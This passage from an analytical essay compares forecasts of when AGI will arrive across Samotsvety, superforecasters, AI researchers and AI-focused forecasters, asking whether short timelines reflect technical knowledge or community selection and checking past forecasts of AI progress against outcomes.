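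Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, "which can lead to correlated errors". Yet they treat the move toward earlier dates as a strong signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models that they call independent. If the warning is right, that agreement should count for less. In their acknowledgments, they thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for comments, which illustrates how small the field is. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to transform the economy slowly, so they did not consult only one side.

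Habit may be one source of shared error. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were asked. Samotsvety's date was 18 years away in January 2023, and Cotra and Metaculus both gave 2040 in 2022, which was also 18 years away. However, the analysis used limited data, and such a habit would have kept the date at a constant distance, whereas Metaculus's date was only about four years away by mid-2026.

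### How selection could make generalists too cautious

Superforecasters were also selected, and the process may have favored people who expect little to change. Most geopolitical questions ask whether something dramatic will happen within a few months, and it usually does not. Someone who habitually underestimates change can do well on such questions for a long time.

Suppose a tournament has 20 independent questions, each about an event with a 10% chance. One forecaster correctly says 10% every time, and another says 2%. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score if none of the events happens, or if only one does (an average of 0.048 against 0.050). The less accurate forecaster therefore has a 39% chance of winning. Over 200 questions, that chance falls to about 2%. A long record therefore makes this outcome unlikely when the questions are independent, but it helps less when they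 all come from the same few uneventful years.

The penalty for underestimating the probability of rare events is also small. Forecasting 2% when the true probability is 10% worsens the expected score by only 0.08², or 0.0064 per question. A tournament could therefore select people who forecast ordinary politics very well but are too reluctant to predict upheaval. The example shows only that superforecasters' scores might not reveal this fault, not that they have it.

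However, Samotsvety's members, half of whom are superforecasters, went through much the same process. If tournaments reward caution, Samotsvety's members should be cautious too, which makes their short timelines more surprising.

Generalist groups may also lose the people who expect AGI soonest. A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI will transform the world within 20 years may stop predicting elections and go to work on AI. In the joining model, if half of the forecasters with short timelines left for this reason, the average among those who remained would fall from 16% to about 13%. This modest effect would add to the difference between the groups even if neither knew more than the other.

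### When knowledge and selection look the same

Someone who studies AI, comes to expect AGI soon and then joins a group that discusses it will look the same as someone who joined because of a prior belief. Surveys of experts have a similar problem. Steinert and Ruggeri (2020) find that experts whose research is closest to a survey's subject are the most likely to take part, so self-selection can make a sample better informed as well as less representative. They also find that highly cited researchers are less likely to respond, so respondents are not always the most accomplished.

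The joining model can include learning as well as selection. Suppose some members join with long timelines, then move from 10% to 40% because of what they learn. Each row below gives a group average of 32%.

| How much likelier forecasters with short timelines are to join | Members with short timelines on joining | Other members who must change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 20% | 67% |
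| 3 times | 43% | 53% |
| 5 times | 56% | 40% |
| 11 times | 73% | 0% |

Moderate selection and moderate learning would together explain Samotsvety's forecast. This seems more plausible than either extreme, but the group's average is not enough to determine which row is closest to the truth. Determining that would require members' forecasts from before they joined, which Samotsvety has not published as a set. Even with those forecasts, a change of mind after joining would not by itself support the familiarity explanation, because members may have absorbed a one-sided set of arguments.

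Advocates of the selection explanation sometimes point to what members did later. The clearest case is Lifland, who went on to co-write *AI 2027* and forecast AGI full time. Sempere (2024) published seven members' probabilities that various catastrophes would kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade. He related the results to the work of Sentinel, an organisation that tries to avert or reduce catastrophes as they begin. Other members followed different careers. Molly Hickman, for example, developed ways to identify useful forecasting questions at the Forecasting Research Institute, then became a product manager at Metaculus (Federation of American Scientists, *Molly Hickman*).

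Some members later worked on AI risk, which shows that they took the subject seriously but is weak evidence about why they gave short timelines in 2022. Anyone who concluded that AGI had a one-in-three chance of arriving within 20 years would have a good reason to change careers. A job can also influence forecasts, but Lifland's later job cannot have influenced his 2022 forecast.

Lifland's earlier forecasts are more informative. A group that chose its members for their short timelines would not have chosen him in 2021, when his median was still 2060. But he attributed part of a later shift toward earlier dates to the people he was spending time with.

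## Whether the gap follows technical knowledge or community ties

Lifland learned about AI in the same years that he spent more time with people who expected AGI soon, so his history cannot show which mattered more. People with only one of these influences are more informative. If knowledge of machine learning produces short timelines, AI specialists outside effective altruism should give dates close to Samotsvety's, and superforecasters who know about AI should give earlier dates than those who don't. If community ties produce short timelines, forecasters with ties to effective altruism should expect AGI sooner than equally informed forecasters without them, and AI specialists outside the community should be closer to the generalists.

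The published results of several forecasts from 2022 and 2023 divide forecasters by technical expertise or by community ties, but not by both at once, so none of them cleanly separates the two influences.

### Samotsvety's members with and without earlier ties

When Lifland published the September 2022 forecasts, he expected some readers to suspect in-group bias, so he gave separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined.

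Samotsvety did not publish figures for the other six members, but they can be estimated from the published ones. For AGI within 20 years, the figure for all eleven members is 32%, or odds of 0.47, and the figure for the five is 26%, or odds of 0.35. If each figure were a plain geometric mean of members' odds, the eleven members' odds would multiply to 0.47¹¹ and the five members' to 0.35⁵. Dividing the first product by the second and taking the sixth root gives odds of 0.60 for the other six, or a probability of about 37.5%. The last column of the table applies the same method to all five questions.

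| Question | All eleven | Five without strong earlier ties | Other six, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 38% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 69% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 76% |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 53% |

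Members with strong earlier ties to effective altruism put the odds of AGI within 20 years about 1.7 times as high as the other members did, but they thought AGI by 2100 was less likely. They put the odds of an AI takeover about 3.7 times as high. Different timelines cannot explain much of the disagreement about risk, because the disagreement was just as large on the last question, where everyone had to assume AGI by 2070. Ties to effective altruism therefore seem more closely associated with pessimism about AGI's effects than with expecting it soon.

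The estimates are rough because Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers before averaging. If he did the same for the smaller group, its 26% comes from only three people. For all eleven members, the published range of 10% to 70% supplies the dropped answers, and including them changes the average only from 32% to 32.3%. Nobody outside the group knows which answers he dropped from the five. Depending on what they were, the full averages could be anywhere from 22% for the five and 43% for the other six, a gap of 21 points, to 34% and 31%, which would slightly reverse the gap.

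These differences could also be due to chance. Judging from the range of answers, a random split of Samotsvety's eleven members into groups of five and six would produce differences as large as those observed roughly a third of the time for AGI within 20 years and about a quarter of the time for takeover. The contrast between timelines and risk is therefore suggestive at best.

The five members' forecast is more useful for comparison with the superforecasters. The five gave a 26% chance by late 2042, while the XPT's closing survey implies about 6% for the superforecasters. Leaving out everyone who arrived with strong ties to effective altruism narrows the gap between the groups only from 26 percentage points to about 20. If the community explains the rest, its influence must have come through something other than those earlier ties.

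The five might have given different forecasts on their own, because they answered as members of a group that had already discussed AI risk together. The split also does not directly measure the effect of technical knowledge. Samotsvety published no separate forecast for the members with some AI expertise and did not identify which of them had strong ties.

### AI specialists and other experts in the XPT

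The XPT allows a more direct test of technical knowledge, because Hadshar reports the AI specialists' forecasts separately. The "all experts" column includes those specialists along with experts on nuclear war, biological threats and existential risk in general. The number of people who answered is in parentheses.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI", median year | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (23–24) | 2046 (9) |
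| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% (27–32) | 3% (12–15) | 9% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32) | 45.5% (12–15) | 46% (5) |
| AGI by 2070, closing survey | 13% (78) | 25% (59) | 20% (23) |
| A year of economic growth above 15% by 2070, closing survey | 3.8% (78) | 16% (58) | 15% (23) |

The AI specialists gave the same median date for advanced AI as the other experts, and in the closing survey they gave AGI a lower chance than the others did. This suggests that technical knowledge was not the main reason for early dates.

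The difference in the closing survey is larger than it looks, because the table compares the AI specialists with a group that includes them. At least 30 of the 59 experts must have given AGI by 2070 a chance of 25% or more. At most 11 of the 23 AI specialists can have done so, since their median was 20%. So at least 19 of the other 36 experts gave 25% or more, and their median was therefore at least 25%. Experts on other risks thus gave AGI about twice the chance that superforecasters did, and a somewhat higher chance than the AI specialists did.

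Community ties could explain this pattern. The tournament's organisers found that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But the published forecasts do not separate attendees from non-attendees. Some of the other experts had worked on existential risk in general, so they may have spent years reading about advanced AI without being machine learning specialists. The result therefore counts against Thomas Larsen's version of the familiarity explanation, which stresses technical understanding, more than against Lifland's, which stresses time spent thinking about where AI is heading.

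The XPT's AI specialists, at 20%, are also much closer to its superforecasters, at 13%, than to Samotsvety, whose September forecasts imply about 52% for 2070. Even if technical knowledge explained the whole difference between the specialists and the superforecasters, it would account for only seven of the 39 points between the superforecasters and Samotsvety.

Small samples make these results uncertain, as the AI specialists' answers about economic growth show. During the tournament, five specialists gave a median chance of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. In the closing survey, 23 answered the same question and the median was 5%. The five who chose to answer during the tournament were probably unusually confident about AI, and the same may be true of the five who answered the Bostrom question. Those five gave a 46% chance by 2050, above the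 roughly 38% implied by Samotsvety's September forecasts. The 23 specialists also contradicted themselves, with a median of 15% for such growth by 2070 but only 5% by 2100. A five-point difference between the specialists' AGI forecast and the other experts' is therefore weak evidence.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, called the Institute's experts, who included the AI specialists, "a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He said the organisers wrote to people at academic labs, companies and think tanks, and asked their own professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts. Many more experts than superforecasters then dropped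 out. If AI specialists who thought the subject overblown were less willing to apply or stay, the remaining specialists gave earlier dates than the field as a whole would have.

Superforecasters have a community of their own. In the XPT, they predicted other participants' forecasts better than the experts did. In a companion summary on AI risk, Hadshar attributes this advantage to their success in predicting each other, since both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar suggests this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Shared habits of thought could partly explain their late dates, as well as Samotsvety's early ones.

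The XPT groups, like Samotsvety's members, disagreed more about risk than about timelines. AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. When asked in the closing survey to assume AGI by 2070, the specialists gave 6% and the superforecasters 1%. Under that assumption, the specialists' odds of extinction were about six times the superforecasters', compared with 1.7 times for AGI arriving by 2070.

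The smaller study of AI risk that followed in 2023 recruited the experts in its concerned group largely through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the wider effective altruism movement, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Yet these experts and the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, agreed closely on the chance of powerful AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about risk.

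The two groups disagreed less, even about risk, when asked about a longer period. Rodriguez and Harris report Karger's description of a question that covered a wider set of bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, including a collapse of the human population. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance and the skeptics 30%. Since the organisers picked people for their views on risk, the study cannot show that community ties caused the disagreement.

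### Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report

Good Judgment ran an exercise that comes closer to isolating technical knowledge, because all the participants were superforecasters reviewing the same report, which most of Samotsvety's members had also read. Good Judgment labelled each reviewer an AI expert or a non-expert. Joe Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) describes the exercise. The FTX Future Fund initiated it, and Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for it after FTX collapsed.

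Carlsmith's first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, can make plans, and understand their strategic situation. In September 2022, the same month as Samotsvety's first AGI forecasts, 21 superforecasters working separately estimated the premise's probability.

| Probability that the first premise is true | Ten AI experts | Eleven non-experts |
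|---|---|---|
| Median | 75% | 60% |
| Mean | 62% | 55% |
| Lowest and highest | 9% and 91.5% | 5% and 90% |

The AI experts were somewhat more confident that such systems would be feasible by 2070, as the familiarity explanation predicts. But both groups included people who thought this very unlikely and people who thought it nearly certain. The answers varied so much that if these 21 people were divided at random, the difference in means would be at least this large more than half the time. Any effect of technical knowledge was small compared with the disagreements among people who had it. The experts' median probability of an existential catastrophe was also no higher, at about 0.15%, compared with a few tenths of a percent for the non-experts.

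The test has two weaknesses. "AI expert" was Good Judgment's own label, and it may have covered anything from a research career to a few years of programming. The 2070 deadline can also hide disagreement about timing, since two forecasters could both give 75% while one expected the systems in the 2030s and the other in the 2060s.

Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge each other, and other superforecasters joined in. By the final round in May 2023, the median for the first premise, that such systems would be feasible by 2070, had risen from 67.5% to 80%. Carlsmith, who worked for a foundation at the center of effective altruism's work on AI, had given 65%. Nuño Sempere of Samotsvety gave about 40% for what appears to be the same premise. If early dates came mainly from the community, one would expect both men to have given higher figures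 than the superforecasters.

The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith about what would happen afterward. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them merely attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
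| Some seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters. Multiplying the last three gives 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, a fiftyfold difference. (These products are only approximate for the superforecasters, because they combine medians from different people. The superforecasters' own overall estimate was 1%, five times what the six medians multiply to.)

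The exercise gives less support to the familiarity explanation on AGI itself. In May 2023 the superforecasters gave a 12% chance of AGI by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Before ChatGPT was released, Samotsvety had already given a 32% chance for almost the same date as the first of these, though the definitions of AGI may not match exactly. The superforecasters had read Carlsmith's report or discussed it with people who had, and they had been able to use ChatGPT for about six months, but their forecast was only about a quarter of the way from the XPT's closing survey to Samotsvety's.

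Carlsmith noticed a tension in the superforecasters' answers: they gave 80% to his first premise but 40% to AGI by the same year. The two forecasts are compatible, since AI could plan and act strategically without being able to do most jobs, but he was unsure whether the definitions differed enough to justify the gap. The superforecasters seem to have become more cautious when the question used the term AGI, as they had in the XPT.

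Carlsmith explained why the superforecasters had not changed his mind much, and he treated their lower estimates of AI risk as the view of people who had engaged with the arguments in some depth. A participant in the XPT objected that most superforecasters in that tournament had not, and that there was barely any debate in his part of it. The objection applies less to Good Judgment's exercise, which required each of the original 21 reviewers to go through Carlsmith's argument premise by premise.

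### AI researchers outside the community

Surveys of AI researchers reach many technical experts who have no particular connection to effective altruism. Through 2022, these surveys gave later dates than Samotsvety's. Three that Hadshar lists, from 2017 to 2019, had medians between 2060 and 2068 for AI that could outperform people at every task, or a similar milestone. The 2022 survey had a median of about 2060. In January 2023, the mean of Samotsvety forecasters' medians for AGI was 2041, though for an easier milestone.

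If knowledge of machine learning were enough to produce short timelines, people who published research on it should have had them by then. An advocate of the familiarity explanation can reply that most researchers work on narrow problems and seldom think about the whole field. Benjamin Todd makes this point in the 80,000 Hours review, noting that someone can publish AI papers as a specialist in one type of algorithm. But on that account, short timelines come from attention to long-run trends in AI rather than from technical knowledge. That attention is hard to separate from contact with the effective altruism community, because much of the writing in 2022 about when AGI would arrive came from people in or near it.

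The 2023 survey is better evidence for the familiarity explanation. Its thousands of participants were chosen because they had recently published AI papers. Their median date for AI that can do every task was 2047, but they gave a 25% chance of it by about 2032, which is close to Samotsvety's 31% chance of AGI by 2030. So by 2023, forecasters did not have to belong to effective altruism to consider AGI in the early 2030s a serious possibility.

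The same researchers gave much later dates when asked a more concrete question. They gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. An AI that outperforms people at every task can also do an AI researcher's job, so it makes little sense to give the first a 25% chance and the second 5% by nearly the same date. The researchers presumably knew more about AI research than about any other job the survey could have asked about. If their answer about that job is closer to what they believed, they were nearer to the superforecasters than to Samotsvety.

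Selection affects these surveys too, though probably less than it affects a forecasting group. Only 17% of the researchers invited in 2022 replied, and those who took AGI seriously may have been more willing to do so. Correcting for this would probably make the researchers' dates later and further from Samotsvety's.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel, LEAP, whose experts were chosen for their standing and include highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, prominent economists and influential policy specialists. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that these experts' median year for AGI was slightly later than that of the panel's superforecasters. Because the expert median combines forecasts from AI scientists, economists and others, it may hide earlier dates among the people who build the systems.

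The heads of AI companies are technically informed, and they did give very early dates. In January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, they were saying that AGI would arrive in two to five years. They can see systthat nobody outside their companies has used, which gives them knowledge that academic researchers and superforecasters lack. But they are also raising money for a technology whose value depends on its arriving soon. And people who thought AGI was 50 years away would have had little reason to start or lead such companies.

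## Who has been more accurate about AI progress

The heads of AI companies have an obvious interest in predicting AGI soon, but their forecasts can still be checked against what happens. None of the AGI forecasts described so far has resolved. Many shorter-term forecasts about test scores, spending and revenue have, so we can use them to partly test both explanations. If superforecasters gave late AGI dates because they knew too little about AI, they should also have underestimated its progress since 2022, and by more than better-informed people did. If AI-focused forecasters gave early dates because of what their community believed, they should have overestimated that progress.

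Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than specialists did. But AI-focused forecasters have also underestimated it more often than overestimated it, which one would not expect from the selection explanation.

### Benchmarks in the XPT

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The XPT, which closed in October 2022, included questions about three of them: MATH (problems from high-school competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Participants also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes. The domain experts on these questions were the participants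 who specialized in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by that date, and the experts had given 8.6%. Their Brier scores were (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

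The two forecasts have almost equally bad Brier scores, but the likelihood ratio separates them more clearly. This ratio is the probability the experts gave to the outcome divided by the probability the superforecasters gave, or 8.6/2.3 ≈ 3.7. A reader who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should, after the gold medal, favor the experts' by 3.7 to 1, or about 79% to 21%. This ranks the two groups but doesn't show that the experts forecast well, since a forecaster who had said 80% would have beaten them by more than 9 to 1.

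Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but that greatly overstates the evidence. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and this surprise probably explains all four results. Forecasts on the three benchmark questions are also harder to judge in absolute terms than forecasts on the olympiad question, because a test score can take many values and even a good forecaster has to spread her probability widely. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY may have been a respectable forecast.

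Superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had superforecasters on the forecasting site Hypermind predict the best scores on the MMLU and MATH benchmarks as of June 2022. Ajeya Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that they expected 57% on MMLU, where the best system reached 68%. On MATH, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best system reached 50%.

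Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than they did, so his knowledge of machine learning did not help him. A year later he published forecasts for mid-2023, and the results fell near the middle of his range, at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. According to Sarma and colleagues, his forecasts and the Metaculus community's were the best calibrated in the experiment, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress in the second year.

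This is some of the better evidence for the familiarity explanation. Everyone had seen the same surprise in 2022, and the people who followed machine learning adjusted to it faster. But the evidence covers only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt is one person who chose to publish his forecasts.

### Spending on training

Forecasters in the XPT also predicted how much the developers of the largest AI experiment would spend on computing power. For 2024, the median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, who included specialists in other risks because few AI specialists answered. Hadshar compares these forecasts with Epoch's estimate that the largest reasonable training run in 2023 would cost $60 million. If Epoch was right, the superforecasters' median for 2024 was little more than half of what a developer could already have spent in 2023.

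The forecasts diverged further over longer periods. Superforecasters' answers implied that spending would grow 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range, based on past trends, was 34% to 91%. Starting from $60 million in 2023, Epoch's rates lead to between about $465 million and $5.6 billion by 2030. According to Cotra, both XPT groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. She thought a run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Her forecast is hard to score because AI companies disclose little about their training runs.

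Experts did not do much better than superforecasters on this question, and discussion seems to have made their forecasts worse. A commenter on Cotra's post who checked the full tournament report said that experts had started with much higher forecasts and lowered them after talking to other participants, while superforecasters had raised theirs only slightly.

The teams' written reasons show that the low forecasts came only partly from ignorance. Some forecasters thought costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, or that technology companies were about to cut their budgets. One suggested that researchers had been "showing off" with their recent spending. Others cited DeepMind's research on a model called Chinchilla, which had recently shown that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. These forecasters expected a shortage of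 text to keep the next models small and cheap. They needed to follow machine learning fairly closely to make that argument, but it still led them to a low forecast. Many of the higher forecasts came from people who followed Cotra's projections, so on this question deferring to a prominent figure in the AI risk community improved people's forecasts.

### The tournament's other questions

The specialists' advantage disappears when the comparison includes all 38 questions that had resolved. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute scored experts only on questions in their own fields, so questions outside their expertise do not explain the result.

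Part of the reason is that both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts expected more of it.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

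Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did. The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Some of the AI specialists' advantage may have come from a general tendency among specialists to be optimistic about their own field, which would make their forecasts more accurate whenever a technology does better than expected. Two climate questions are too few to establish this tendency, but they weaken the case that the AI specialists did better because they understood the subject better.

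Participants of both kinds easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants could not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The choice of questions somewhat favored the formulas, because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

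Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various long-run catastrophes were. Neither the specialists' nor the superforecasters' view of AI risk can therefore be defended by citing the tournament's most accurate forecasters. The Institute tested this for risks, but its summary includes no matching result for AGI dates.

### Forecasters who follow AI closely

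The XPT's specialists knew about AI, but most had no forecasting record. Results from forecasters with both AI knowledge and a forecasting record are more scattered. The first come from a tournament with prize money that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved.

If a set of forecasts is unbiased, the true values should fall evenly across the ranges that forecasters predicted. Over the whole tournament they did, but Metaculus's forecasters made opposite errors on different topics. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies.

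Some of these measures had little to do with AI progress. The computing questions included the total power of the top 500 supercomputers, which mainly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published over six months depends partly on when conferences are held. The underestimates on benchmarks are more relevant, and forecasters made similar ones in Steinhardt's contest and the XPT.

The forecasts were mediocre, with an average logarithmic score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Spreading probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored zero, and about 30% of the tournament's forecasts did worse. In a smaller, private round in 2019 and 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts scored 1.766 on 11 numerical questions. The questions were different, so the higher score may not reflect greater skill. However, this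 group's forecasts showed no sign of bias toward fast progress, even though the selection explanation implies that such a bias is most likely in this group.

The forecasts that AI Digest collected for 2025 come from people with even stronger views. Epoch AI found that half of the 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought the chance of an extremely bad outcome was above 10%. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so they were the kind of self-selected group that the selection explanation describes. Cotra ranked third among the respondents and Peter Wildeford 14th.

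| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software engineering | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
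| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents overestimated progress on one benchmark, underestimated it on two and were almost exactly right about the other two. Their task was easier than that of the XPT's participants because they were forecasting one year ahead rather than nearly three. Still, their forecasts show no sign that expecting AGI soon led them to exaggerate near-term progress.

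Their worst error was on revenue, where they guessed barely half the true figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it actually grew 4.8-fold. They also greatly overestimated public concern about technology.

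The median respondent also did poorly at predicting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for its model autonomy rating, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

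### How *AI 2027* has held up

The clearest case of AI-focused forecasters overestimating the pace of progress is the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with actual outcomes and estimated in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

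At 75% of the scenario's pace, events it places at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would take 44 months and happen around the end of 2028. That is a modest error for such a bold forecast. The scenario was meant to describe the most likely course of events, and Lifland's own median for AGI was already four years later, so the slower pace does not show that his median was too early.

The overall figure combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation and AI's boost to AI research were also below the predictions. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

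The time horizon of AI systems was either on schedule or well behind, depending on the baseline. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The 65% figure also depends on the method of averaging. It gives each category of prediction equal weight, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this second method was worse and reported the lower figure, which is reassuring because they were grading their own predictions.

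By late 2026, their model was seriously wrong in the opposite direction. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that even its most aggressive version had assigned less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speedup that METR's estimates implied in November. If METR's figure is counted as the outcome, the Brier score is at least 0.96² = 0.92, almost as bad as the superforecasters' 0.95 on the olympiad. This forecast was also less than three months old, whereas the superforecasters were forecasting nearly three years ahead.

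METR's figure is a rough estimate, so the model may have been less wrong than this score suggests. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration, the AI speedup is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74, which matches the 1.7. At the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times the historical rate, the same calculation gives an AI speedup of only about 1.2. The authors considered several explanations for the model's failure but could not settle on one.

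Lifland, Samotsvety's best-known AI forecaster, had underestimated AI before. In 2022 he moved his AGI median earlier because results on two tests surprised him. The tests appear to have been MATH and MMLU, where the results also surprised the superforecasters on Hypermind.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that only the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it.

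Todd has a stake in the conclusion that nearly everyone underestimated AI. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for the companies' hype. He also chose which forecasts to compare and did not score every group by the same rule. But he reports his own errors in detail, and other sources support some of his main examples.

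His formal forecasts came from LEAP, which he joined as a panelist in August 2025. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and by his account AI reached 53% a year early. Both forecasts for 2026 were still higher than most of the panel's. He did better at forecasting the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, while most of the panel predicted three, which AI reached in April.

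The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes how its panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected a score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterward. It did so by solving five of only 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so reaching the 2030 forecast five years early is weaker evidence of rapid progress than it seems. The Institute also found that experts and superforecasters on the panel usually made similar forecasts, but that experts tended to expect more progress where they disagreed.

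Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd may have guessed too high, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of the year.

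Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. The surveyed researchers knew far more about machine learning than most superforecasters do, yet their median was about 28 years too late. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the familiarity explanation based on technical knowledge.

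Todd is fairly generous to company leaders, estimating that things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. A threefold delay, the top of that range, would turn a five-year AGI forecast into 15 years. The leaders' public statements are also often too vague to score, unlike a panelist's percentage.

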